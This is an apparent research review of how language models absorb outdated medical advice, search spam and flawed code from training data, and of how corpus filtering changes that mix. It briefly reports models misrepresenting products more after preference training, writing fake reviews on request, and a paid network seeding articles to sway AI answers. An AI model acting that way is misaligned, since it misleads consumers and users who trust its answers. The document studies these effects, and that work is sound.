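For about two decades, doctors adjusted estimates of kidney function for race. The rate at which kidneys filter blood is hard to measure, so doctors estimate it from blood tests and a few facts about the patient. The first widely used formula, from 1999, gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same results, on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this a misconception that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, kidney specialists and obstetricians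 had begun removing race from their formulas by 2021, and the main lung societies followed in 2023.

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues showed that four commercial models repeated debunked race-based medical claims, as *Same child, different risk* recounts. The models probably learned these errors from their training data, because random mistakes would rarely match old medical beliefs so closely. But those models are long obsolete, and no one seems to have published a retest with current ones.

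### Questions whose answers changed

Race adjustment is one of many clinical practices that have been reversed. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses a catalogue of 395 once-standard practices that randomised trials later overturned.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested models on this kind of change using Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question. They had a language model turn 16,501 review abstracts into a question set called MedRevQA, in which each answer is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A second set, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed in a later review, and two annotators checked its answers by hand. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The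 2011 review found too little evidence to say, while the 2019 review found that they may help a little.

Eight models answered from memory at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 32.0% to 40.6% of answers matched the outdated verdict, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

These percentages don't support that conclusion. A model that picked one of the three answers at random would match the outdated verdict a third of the time. A cautious model would also seem outdated on this test, because "not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but the latest verdict for only 160. A model that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did.

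Vladika and colleagues also graded each model against both the outdated and the latest verdicts, using an F1 score averaged over the three answers. Six models scored higher on the outdated verdicts, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. OLMo 2 scored 2.9 points higher on the latest verdicts, and Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher. But a model that always answered "not enough information" would score 5.2 points higher on the outdated verdicts, and one that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the latest. Every model's difference except Llama 3.3's falls within that range, so the differences may reflect how readily a model answers "supported" rather than which verdicts it learned.

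The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read a large number of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong answer. Many of the Cochrane reviews the models mentioned were a decade old.

The researchers also searched for the reviews' titles in Dolma, which they give as OLMo 2's training corpus. Mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, probably because older reviews have had longer to spread. This fits the idea that old advice is over-represented, but a mention of a title doesn't show which verdict the surrounding text supports. Updated Cochrane reviews usually keep their titles, so the search can't distinguish between versions. Raw counts may also be a weaker guide than shares, as they were for Jia and colleagues. And OLMo 2, the only model whose corpus the researchers could search, did better on the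 latest verdicts.

### Newer models and dated guidelines

The models in that study came out between August 2023 and January 2025. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) included some newer models in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, and their test separates outdated answers from other mistakes. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and had a language model write 721 multiple-choice questions about the changes between them. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know".

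| Share of answers | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Current recommendation | 70.7% | 54.9% |
| Outdated recommendation | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Either of the two wrong alternatives | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| "I don't know" or no valid answer | 11.4% | 5.8% |

The outdated recommendation made up 84% of GPT-5's wrong choices, compared with the third expected if it had guessed among the three wrong options. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than the much smaller Llama model, but a larger share of them were outdated advice. For Llama, the share was 64%.

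This is good evidence that models retain outdated advice, though it may overstate the effect. A recommendation that experts once published is probably harder to reject than an alternative that a language model invented. The questions also named the guideline and its year, so they tested recall of a specific guideline rather than the advice models give by default.

The frequency of old advice in the corpus explains only part of the pattern. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current recommendations fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the corpus. But models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended as on the current version. Questions about earlier versions should have been easier if the models had mostly learned old advice.

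Models are also poor at connecting advice with dates. Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether an old and a new recommendation were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78% of cases and switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 4%. A model that can't tell when a recommendation applied may have trouble recognising that it is outdated.

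A study of kidney disease gives another reason to doubt that models simply lag behind current practice. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested whether four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could spot missing treatments in 100 invented cases. They almost always noticed when a patient should have been taking one of the newer drugs, SGLT2 inhibitors or finerenone. Results for an older class, RAS inhibitors, varied much more between models. A simple lag would produce the opposite pattern, although deciding who needs the older drugs may just be harder.

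Developers can train a model on contrasts between current and non-current advice, as Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did for cancer in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They can also include the new guideline with the question, but even then the best model tested in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) fully applied only 77.9% of revisions.

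### Do models recommend too much preventive care?

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, grades screening tests, counselling and preventive drugs for particular groups of people. It advises against some of these services, so its grades can help show whether models recommend care that people don't need.

In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) tested 35 models on all 142 of the panel's recommendations, testing 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026. For each recommendation, GPT-4o wrote a question from a suitable patient, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and asks about aneurysm screening. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the panel.

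In 2025, the best model agreed with the panel 66.9% of the time. In 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed 87.8% of the time. Three models were tested in both years and their results barely changed, so the improvement came from newer models, not an easier test.

| Grade | The panel's position | Recommendations | Agreement, 2025 | Agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends, substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
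| B | Recommends, moderate benefit or less certainty | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | Leaves it to doctor and patient | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | Advises against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I | Finds too little evidence | 58 | 28% | 41% |

If models tend to overtreat, their agreement should be lower under grade D. In 2025, agreement was 11 points lower under grade D than under grade B, but by 2026 the two were nearly equal. Even the 2025 gap doesn't show that models were recommending useless tests, because a vague answer also counts as disagreement.

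Vagueness was the main problem. The judging model classed 98% of answers in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or telling the user to seek more information. These included many answers it had counted as agreeing with the panel. This helps explain why agreement was high for grade C, where "discuss it with your doctor" is close to the official advice. About three quarters of the disagreements in 2026 came from grade I, where the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

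The prompt may have encouraged vagueness, since the user asked only for "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Without those words, the share of equivocal answers fell to 51%, but agreement with the panel hardly changed overall.

Models could often reproduce the panel's position more accurately than their advice suggested. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a grade instead of advice, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both matched the panel on 94.4% of recommendations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, raising GPT-5.5's agreement from 81% to 96%. As with security flaws and accessibility, part of the shortfall comes from models not applying information they already have.

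The study had no clinicians for comparison, so it can't show whether models give better preventive advice than doctors. One model also did all the judging. Its two sets of ratings agreed closely, but that doesn't show they were accurate.

### Antibiotics in general practice

Prescribing unnecessary antibiotics is a well-known example of common practice falling short of guidelines. It exposes patients to side effects for no benefit and helps bacteria become resistant. *GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with four general practitioners (GPs), one each from the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Norway. Each GP and model worked through 24 written cases, half of which called for an antibiotic. The researchers marked the answers against national guidelines.

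The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results. Each GP answered for their own country, while the models answered for all four.

| Correct answers | GPs | Models, US | Models, Ireland | Models, UK | Models, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to prescribe | 88% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Which antibiotic | 73% | 85% | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| Dose and duration | 56% | 40% | 18% | 31% | 6% |
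| Correct guideline cited | 100% | 73% | 20% | 60% | 8% |

The models did slightly better than the GPs at deciding whether to prescribe, which is where unnecessary prescribing would show up. But the difference is only about two cases per GP, and the paper doesn't report whether the mistakes were unnecessary prescriptions or missed ones. The researchers also asked the GPs and models which guidelines they had used, which may have made both more careful than usual.

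On dose and duration, the models did much worse than the GPs. One exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 92% right for the UK, compared with 75% for the best GP. All six models are now out of date.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models did best on US guidelines because they were trained mostly on US material. If the doses that were wrong for Norway were correct for the United States, this would be a clear case of models repeating the most common practice in their training data. But the paper doesn't list the wrong doses, so they may have been ordinary errors.

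### Antibiotics in hospital

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model, GPT-5.2, with real prescriptions from 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024. Doctors had given all of these patients antibiotics within 24 hours. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the recorded facts from those 24 hours, along with data on which bacteria were common locally and which drugs worked against them, and asked what it would prescribe.

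Hospitals try to reserve certain broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, for severe or resistant infections. The doctors used at least one of these drugs without a documented reason in 17.0% of admissions, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.2.

Narrower drugs are an improvement only if they work against the infection. For 158 patients, the hospital had identified the bacteria and tested which drugs worked against them. The model's choice would have been active in 110 of these cases and the doctors' choice in 97. But these patients aren't a random selection, because doctors take more samples from some patients than from others.

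The comparison favoured the model in several ways. The researchers wrote the rules for justified use, and the rules counted only reasons that appeared in the records. A doctor may have seen a patient getting worse without writing it down. The model may also have had test results from later in the day than the doctors' decision, and the yearly data on local bacteria could include infections from after the admission. In the study, GPT-5.2 followed these rules more closely than the doctors did, but this doesn't show that patients would have done better.

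The result still counts against the idea that models copy what hospital doctors usually do. In 70% of admissions, the model and the doctors had no drug in common.

### A habit that appeared only in Georgian

The best candidate for a prescribing habit that models inherited from their training data comes from dentistry. *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry* (Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 20 cases. The researchers asked about each case three times in English and three in Georgian, and marked the answers mainly against Scottish guidance.

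All 360 answers were scored as correct on whether to start an antibiotic, but that result depends on a lenient scoring rule. In the first round, 60 answers concerned patients who didn't need an antibiotic, and 48 of these offered a back-up prescription in case the patient got worse. The researchers counted those 48 as correct because the patient wouldn't start the drug straight away. If they had counted any offer of a prescription as a mistake, only 12 of the 60 would have been correct.

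The chatbots' choice of drug depended on the language. When a patient did need an antibiotic, they recommended an acceptable one in all 30 first-round answers in English and in 21 of 30 in Georgian. In eight of the other nine, they recommended co-amoxiclav, which has a broader spectrum than the guidance calls for, and in the ninth they added a second drug. They had chosen acceptable drugs for the same cases in English, so they had the knowledge. Nearly all their mistakes were also of the same kind, as one would expect of a shared error.

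Alkhanishvili and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' answers may reflect regional prescribing practice or Georgian training texts that favour broader-spectrum drugs, but they tested neither explanation. They found no Georgian guideline on dental antibiotics, and co-amoxiclav is a common first choice in many countries. The graders could also see which language each answer was in. The result is suggestive, but showing that the preference came from the training data would require counting what Georgian medical texts recommend.

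### Why overtreatment may not carry over

There is stronger evidence that models inherit outdated advice from their training data than that they inherit a tendency to overtreat. One possible reason is that unnecessary prescriptions usually stay in private medical records, whereas a programmer who publishes code that uses MD5 publishes the bad practice itself. Public medical writing includes many guidelines and articles that warn against overuse, so a model may learn more about what doctors should prescribe than about what they do prescribe. However, medical societies and journals published outdated recommendations as good advice, and many copies remain online.

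This explanation is untested, and it wouldn't cover every kind of overtreatment. Patients discuss their prescriptions on forums, and clinics advertise tests that guidelines advise against. Researchers could compare how often public text and models recommend a particular unnecessary treatment, as Jia and colleagues did for disputed claims.

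## Search-engine spam and model-written text in the corpus

Search-engine spam, unlike medical prescriptions, is published to attract as many visitors as possible, so the crawlers that collect training text can easily reach it. Language models now write some of this spam, so patterns in one model's writing can end up in the training data of the next.

### What counts as spam

Search-engine optimisation means building a page so that search engines rank it higher. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) distinguishes legitimate optimisation, which helps engines match a search with the most relevant pages, from "black hat" methods, which trick them into ranking a page unfairly high. Spam pages exist mainly to rank well and earn money from adverts or from affiliate links, which send readers to a shop that pays the publisher a commission.

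A typical example of search-engine spam is a list of the ten best toasters by someone who has never used any of them, made up of reworded manufacturers' descriptions and filler. By ordinary editorial standards, a reviewer should try the product and disclose any payment. According to *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of adverts made to look like news articles, EU law also bans paid promotion in editorial content unless readers can clearly recognise it, and Australia's consumer regulator prohibits fake testimonials. Affiliate links break no rule in themselves, since a careful reviewer can also earn commissions and disclose the links.

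### How common it is

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" for about a year, until September 2023. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Startpage, which passes on Google's results, and 42% of those from Bing. The researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand. Of Bing's 62, they classed 14 as spam and another nine as review farms, which mass-produce superficial product lists alongside some editorial content. Of Startpage's 45, they classed four as spam and seven as review farms.

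Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer and more repetitive. Google's ranking updates removed some spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates.

However, search results are a poor guide to what a model learns from. In ClueWeb22, a large collection of popular web pages, only 2.35% of the English pages had affiliate links. A request for a product review steers the model towards such pages, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that only a small portion of product reviews on the web use affiliate marketing. A model that imitated web reviews in proportion to their frequency would therefore mostly imitate reviews without it.

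For *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. For 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results came from a site whose text was mostly machine-generated. Such sites aren't necessarily spam, and many belong to plumbers or clinics. But in a broader sample of the web, 79.6% of the mostly machine-generated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of other sites. One group of 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, had published over 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait.

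Repetitive and machine-translated text adds to the problem. Before classifying sites, He and Govindan discarded pages that shared more than half their text with other pages on the same site. This removed almost a quarter of the pages that had passed their earlier quality filters. They also cite research showing that much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated.

### Do models write spam by default?

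There is little direct evidence. A good test would be to ask current models for an ordinary review or article, without mentioning sales, and count the unsupported claims and invented experiences. The test could also measure padding by idea density, roughly the number of separate statements relative to the text's length, as *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) does.

The closest experiment on marketing copy is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which had two small models write sales pitches from descriptions of electronics products. GPT-4o checked each pitch against the description. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B misrepresented the product in 0.9% of pitches and Llama 3.1 8B in 2.3%. These rates are low, but the models were told to stay truthful, and the check didn't cover padding.

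Models can invent experience when asked. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), researchers gave models only product data, such as features and prices, and asked for reviews that looked as human as possible, including slang. Neither people nor detection software could tell the results from real reviews. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that some subscribers to the writing assistant Rytr had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews that potentially contained false information. A 2024 settlement barred Rytr from offering a review generator, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, finding that the alleged facts did not show a violation of the law. In both cases, the people requesting reviews supplied no real experience, so they provide little evidence of how models write when a user wants honest copy.

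The evidence from published text is mixed. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. Months with more AI text didn't have significantly more padding, more factual errors or fewer links to outside sources, but with only 33 months to compare, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. AI-written pages were clearly more similar to one another, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). Constant cheerfulness is typical of marketing copy, but a model could also have learned it from raters who like friendly answers.

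Overused words help to distinguish between these explanations. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tracked words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. The frequency of these words on newly published pages more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2026. They suggest that some kinds of writing are over-represented in training. But a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would use these words about as often as people do. Either models write in a journalistic or academic register whatever the subject, or something after pre-training has amplified a small preference.

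Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards empty rhetoric and unverified claims, because a model can please its raters regardless of whether its statements are true. When El and Zou trained their models further on pitches preferred by simulated customers, misrepresentation rose to as much as 1.4% for Qwen and 2.6% for Llama. That is only a few more pitches per thousand, although the 14% relative increase in the paper's abstract sounds larger. A spammy style may therefore come as much from training on readers' preferences as from the text on the web.

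### How much of the web do models write?

Estimates of how much web text is model-written differ by a factor of three or more, partly because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Share |
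|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, AI-generated or AI-edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, AI-written or substantially AI-edited | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly AI-generated text | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

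New pages show signs of AI more often than the web as a whole, which includes decades of older material. Bestvater's team found such signs in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, close to the 35% for new websites. But the team's figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of the total, according to the Pew Research Center.

The first two rows are harder to reconcile. Both studies used Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram, yet for pages entirely in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times the other figure. They corrected for the detector's mistakes, whereas the 10% is the share of pages it flagged. The two are related by

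share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in the Pew study, so its false-alarm rate is roughly 1%. If the true share of AI-written pages were 32.8%, the detector would have caught only 28% of them, given that it flagged 10% of pages overall. Visokay's team found that it caught about 72% on English test sets. A different threshold or choice of pages may explain the gap, but if the detector did catch 72%, correcting for the pages it missed would raise the 10% to only about 13%.

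False alarms are also a bigger problem on real web pages than on test sets. Visokay's team set the detector to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Their model subtracts these errors, so the final estimate depends heavily on the correction. The detector caught only 36% of AI-written examples in other languages.

He and Govindan judge whole sites from 15 pages each, so occasional mistakes matter less. Their method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written test sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. But it missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models, so its 20.9% estimate is a lower bound. The share had reached 25.0% for sites from the first half of 2025, and the later drop may just mean newer models are harder to detect.

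Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. Official guidance may therefore be changing much less than commercial writing.

### Model-written code

Coding agents often sign their work, so researchers can count signatures instead of guessing AI use from style. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 projects that much other software depends on. The share of commits (saved changes to the code) that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, found an agent's signature on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

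Signatures produce few false alarms but miss a lot. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its official account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Even the combined count leaves out tools that make changes under the programmer's own name.

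A classifier can look for undeclared AI use in the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes one trained on Python functions that people wrote before AI assistants existed and on model-written versions of the same functions. Such a classifier may have the same trouble with newer models as text detectors do.

### The feedback loop

Model-written material can change the share of a practice in four steps:

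1. Developers train a model on a corpus that contains good and bad practice.
2. People use the model to write pages or code, and publish some of the results.
3. Crawlers collect the new material along with older and human-written work.
4. Developers train the next model on this mixture.

If m is the model-written share of the new corpus, the share of bad practice in it is

(1 − m) × h + m × g

where h is the rate of bad practice in the human-written part and g the rate in the model-written part. The loop makes the corpus worse if g is higher than h and better if it is lower. The size of m determines only how large the change is.

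Suppose people store passwords with MD5 in 70% of programs, and a quarter of the next corpus comes from models:

| How the model behaves | MD5 in its programs | MD5 in the next corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus exactly | 70% | 70% |
| Favours the commonest form (temperature 0.5) | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| Writes better code than people do | 40% | 62.5% |

In the second case, the next model trains on a worse corpus and writes MD5 even more often. But as long as people keep writing three quarters of the corpus and don't change their own habits, MD5's share of the corpus settles at 75% after a few rounds, with the models using it 90% of the time.

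Code written by real models could improve some practices in the corpus and worsen others. Publishing all the model-written programs from Rashidi's comparison would improve password hashing in the corpus but also raise the share of login code with a secret key written into it.

However, people don't publish a random sample of what models write. A programmer may fix a flaw in a model's code before sharing it, while a spam publisher may ask for the kind of text an honest writer would avoid. Even if a model's default reviews were better than the average human review, model-written reviews on the web could be worse. People may also copy habits from models, which would change h as well.

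Spam can reach a model's answers without retraining if the model searches the web. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a network that places paid articles for clients to influence AI answers. In a small pilot, researchers asked whether two of these clients were reliable. Five of 25 answers about a stock-advice company and four of 25 about a maker of face masks cited an article from the network defending the client. The articles didn't necessarily succeed, since 19 of the answers about the stock-advice company mentioned a regulatory penalty.

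### Model collapse

A more extreme version of the loop became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues described the effects of training models on the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the two stages they distinguished. In early collapse, the model loses rare material, and in late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

Chance alone can cause the first stage. If 1% of programs use a particular method and the next model is trained on 100 examples, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the examples uses it. Later models can't recover the method if they are trained only on each other's output. Sampling that favours common forms speeds up the loss. If model output at temperature 0.5 replaced the whole corpus each time, MD5's share in the example above would rise from 70% to 84.5%, then 96.7%, then 99.9% over three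 rounds.

The main objection is that developers normally keep the old data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, contrasts replacing the data each round with adding to it. It argues that collapse isn't inevitable when data is added, even though human text becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves the more limited result that keeping the real data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models collapse anyway.

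People also keep publishing new writing. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses a mixture of newly collected real data and model output, and derives how much weight the real data needs to prevent collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a more pessimistic result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

Roughly a quarter of web pages are AI-written or AI-edited, so today's corpora are much closer to a mixture of human and AI text than to a complete replacement of human text. The 2024 result therefore doesn't predict that the next models will collapse. But a corpus can keep its variety and still shift towards a bad practice, as happened in the example with 75% human-written code.

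## Filtering, reweighting and labelling the pre-training data

Before training, developers can remove bad examples from the crawled data, repeat good ones, rewrite bad ones, or keep the bad ones with a label so that a prompt can later specify the good kind. Nobody can read trillions of words, so all four methods need a program to tell good examples from bad, and such programs make mistakes.

### Four ways to change the mixture

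Suppose a corpus contains 100 programs that store passwords, 70 with MD5 and 30 with bcrypt. A detector catches 60% of the MD5 programs and wrongly flags 10% of the bcrypt ones. Removing everything it flags takes out 42 MD5 programs and three bcrypt programs, which leaves 28 and 27. At temperature 1, a model that copies these frequencies will write MD5 about 51% of the time, down from 70%. Near temperature zero, it will still write MD5 almost every time, because MD5 is still more common than bcrypt.

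With b bad and g good examples, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the bad form stays ahead as long as

b × (1 − c) > g × (1 − f)

In this example, the detector would have to catch just over 61% of the bad programs to put bcrypt ahead. If the corpus started at 90 to 10, the detector would have to catch more than 90%.

Developers could instead keep every program and show the model the unflagged ones twice. That gives 98 bad programs and 57 good ones, or 63% bad. More repetition brings the bad share closer to 51% but never below it, because the MD5 programs that the detector missed are repeated too.

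Repetition is more often a way to make up for a strict filter. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept only the top 10% of Arabic web text and repeated it ten times, or the top 20% and repeated it five times, to have enough data for a model with one billion parameters. This restores the volume of text but doesn't change the mixture the filter produced.

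With the same detector, rewriting improves the corpus more, because each successful rewrite replaces a bad example with a good one. If a model repaired all 42 flagged MD5 programs, the corpus would have 28 bad programs and 72 good ones. Repairs often fail, and the models in Rashidi's test fixed only half of the MD5 programs in languages other than Python. Even at that rate, the corpus would have 49 bad programs and 51 good ones.

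In labelling, developers mark each program as "flagged" or "passed" and train the model on all of them. The label then works like any other clue in the context about what kind of writer to imitate. A prompt that starts with "passed" leads the model to imitate the 28 bad and 27 good programs that the filter would have kept.

| Method | Bad | Good | Share bad | More common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
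| None | 70 | 30 | 70% | MD5 |
| Remove flagged programs | 28 | 27 | 51% | MD5 |
| Show unflagged programs twice | 98 | 57 | 63% | MD5 |
| Rewrite flagged programs, half successfully | 49 | 51 | 49% | bcrypt |
| Label everything, then ask for "passed" | 28 | 27 | 51% | MD5 |

The example assumes that the detector misses bad programs at random. Real filters cover only the patterns that someone has encoded, as *Bridging Generation and Training* points out, so they may remove one kind of bad program completely and leave another untouched.

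### Removing flawed code

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tested removal on Python code. They ran the static analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions, a quarter of those in CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code with descriptions. Bandit flagged 6,965, about 6%, for flaws such as use of MD5, hardcoded passwords and queries open to SQL injection. There were too many to check by hand, so some of the flagged functions were probably fine.

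The researchers then trained two models in the same way, one on all the functions and one on the 106,846 that had passed. Both started from CodeT5, a code model that had already been through pre-training, so the filter affected only the last stage. Each model received five short descriptions of risky tasks, three times each. The answers were identical every time, which means the results rest on five programs per model:

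| Task | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered code |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Look up a user in a database | Needs correction, open to SQL injection | Needs correction, secure |
| Run a shell command | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Evaluate an expression | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Load data from a file | Works, secure | Works, secure |

The difference in security comes entirely from one database query. Even the secure version repeats the same condition several times and, once corrected, would report that a user exists whenever the query runs without an error. Xia and Alalfi say their evidence that filtering improves security is weak. Their evidence that it doesn't reduce correctness is no stronger, since both models failed most of the tasks.

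A much larger experiment gives better evidence. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, screened 4.4 million Python functions with Semgrep, which found quality problems in 4.98% and syntax errors in another 0.84%. They further trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on only those that passed. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Filtering reduced the share with quality problems from 5.85% to 2.16%. Both copies solved about half of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small programming problems, so filtering did not noticeably reduce the model's ability.

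Most of these issues were unrelated to security. Total issues fell by 69%, but going by the paper's breakdown, security issues fell by only 45%, from about 5,000 to about 2,800. Semgrep was also used both to screen the training data and to mark the models' code, so the second model may partly have learned to avoid what Semgrep looks for. In one example, the first model hashed the ID of a vehicle listing with MD5, while the second used SHA-256, as Semgrep's warning recommends. That may be fine for a listing, but SHA-256 would be a poor choice for passwords on a login page because, like MD5, it is fast to compute, which makes stolen hashes easier to crack.

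Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and found that almost 98% were correct. This check did not measure how many flaws Semgrep missed, and in Blain and Noiseux's comparison, Semgrep and Bandit missed many. Like the smaller study, Improta and colleagues' study filtered only the data for further training, so neither shows what would happen if a model never saw the flawed code.

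### Does "educational" mean correct?

For ordinary web pages, developers often use a classifier that gives each page a quality score. A well-known example is FineWeb-Edu (2024), for which Llama 3 70B gave a sample of pages scores from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to imitate them. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), Llama produced 450,000 scores, and keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of the data.

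The scoring instructions in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) award points for relevance to school curricula, clear and consistent writing, and usefulness for teaching up to "grade school". None of the points depends on whether the advice is correct or up to date.

The other classifier, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from good examples. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from top-voted answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this favours text written as instructions or as questions and answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that such a classifier may give lower scores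 to news articles because of their format.

An ideal classifier of this second type, trained on equal numbers of good examples and web pages, gives page x the score

p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of such a page among the good examples and p_web(x) its probability on the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a page can therefore score highly by being unlike most of the web, without being typical of the good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly filtered text. The models mostly got better at answering exam-style questions but often got worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The filter was mainly removing junk. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that what it measures is closer to similarity in style or subject than to quality in any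 deeper sense.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of style directly. They told a model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from failing the filter to passing it. Two similar classifiers also gave the reworded pages higher scores.

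Clear presentation is part of what makes a page educational, so some increase is reasonable. But on 100 pages, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the Llama model that the classifier imitates. The researchers had picked pages where rewording made a big difference, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

These filters should help when the fault is in the writing, as with repetitive spam, but probably not when a clear, well-organised page recommends the wrong thing. A friendly tutorial that explains step by step how to store passwords with MD5 could score well on both, while a dense clinical guideline might fail for being too advanced.

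This approach is still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the original FineWeb-Edu instructions and adds only information about the language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses the instructions for German and also scores coherence and information value separately.

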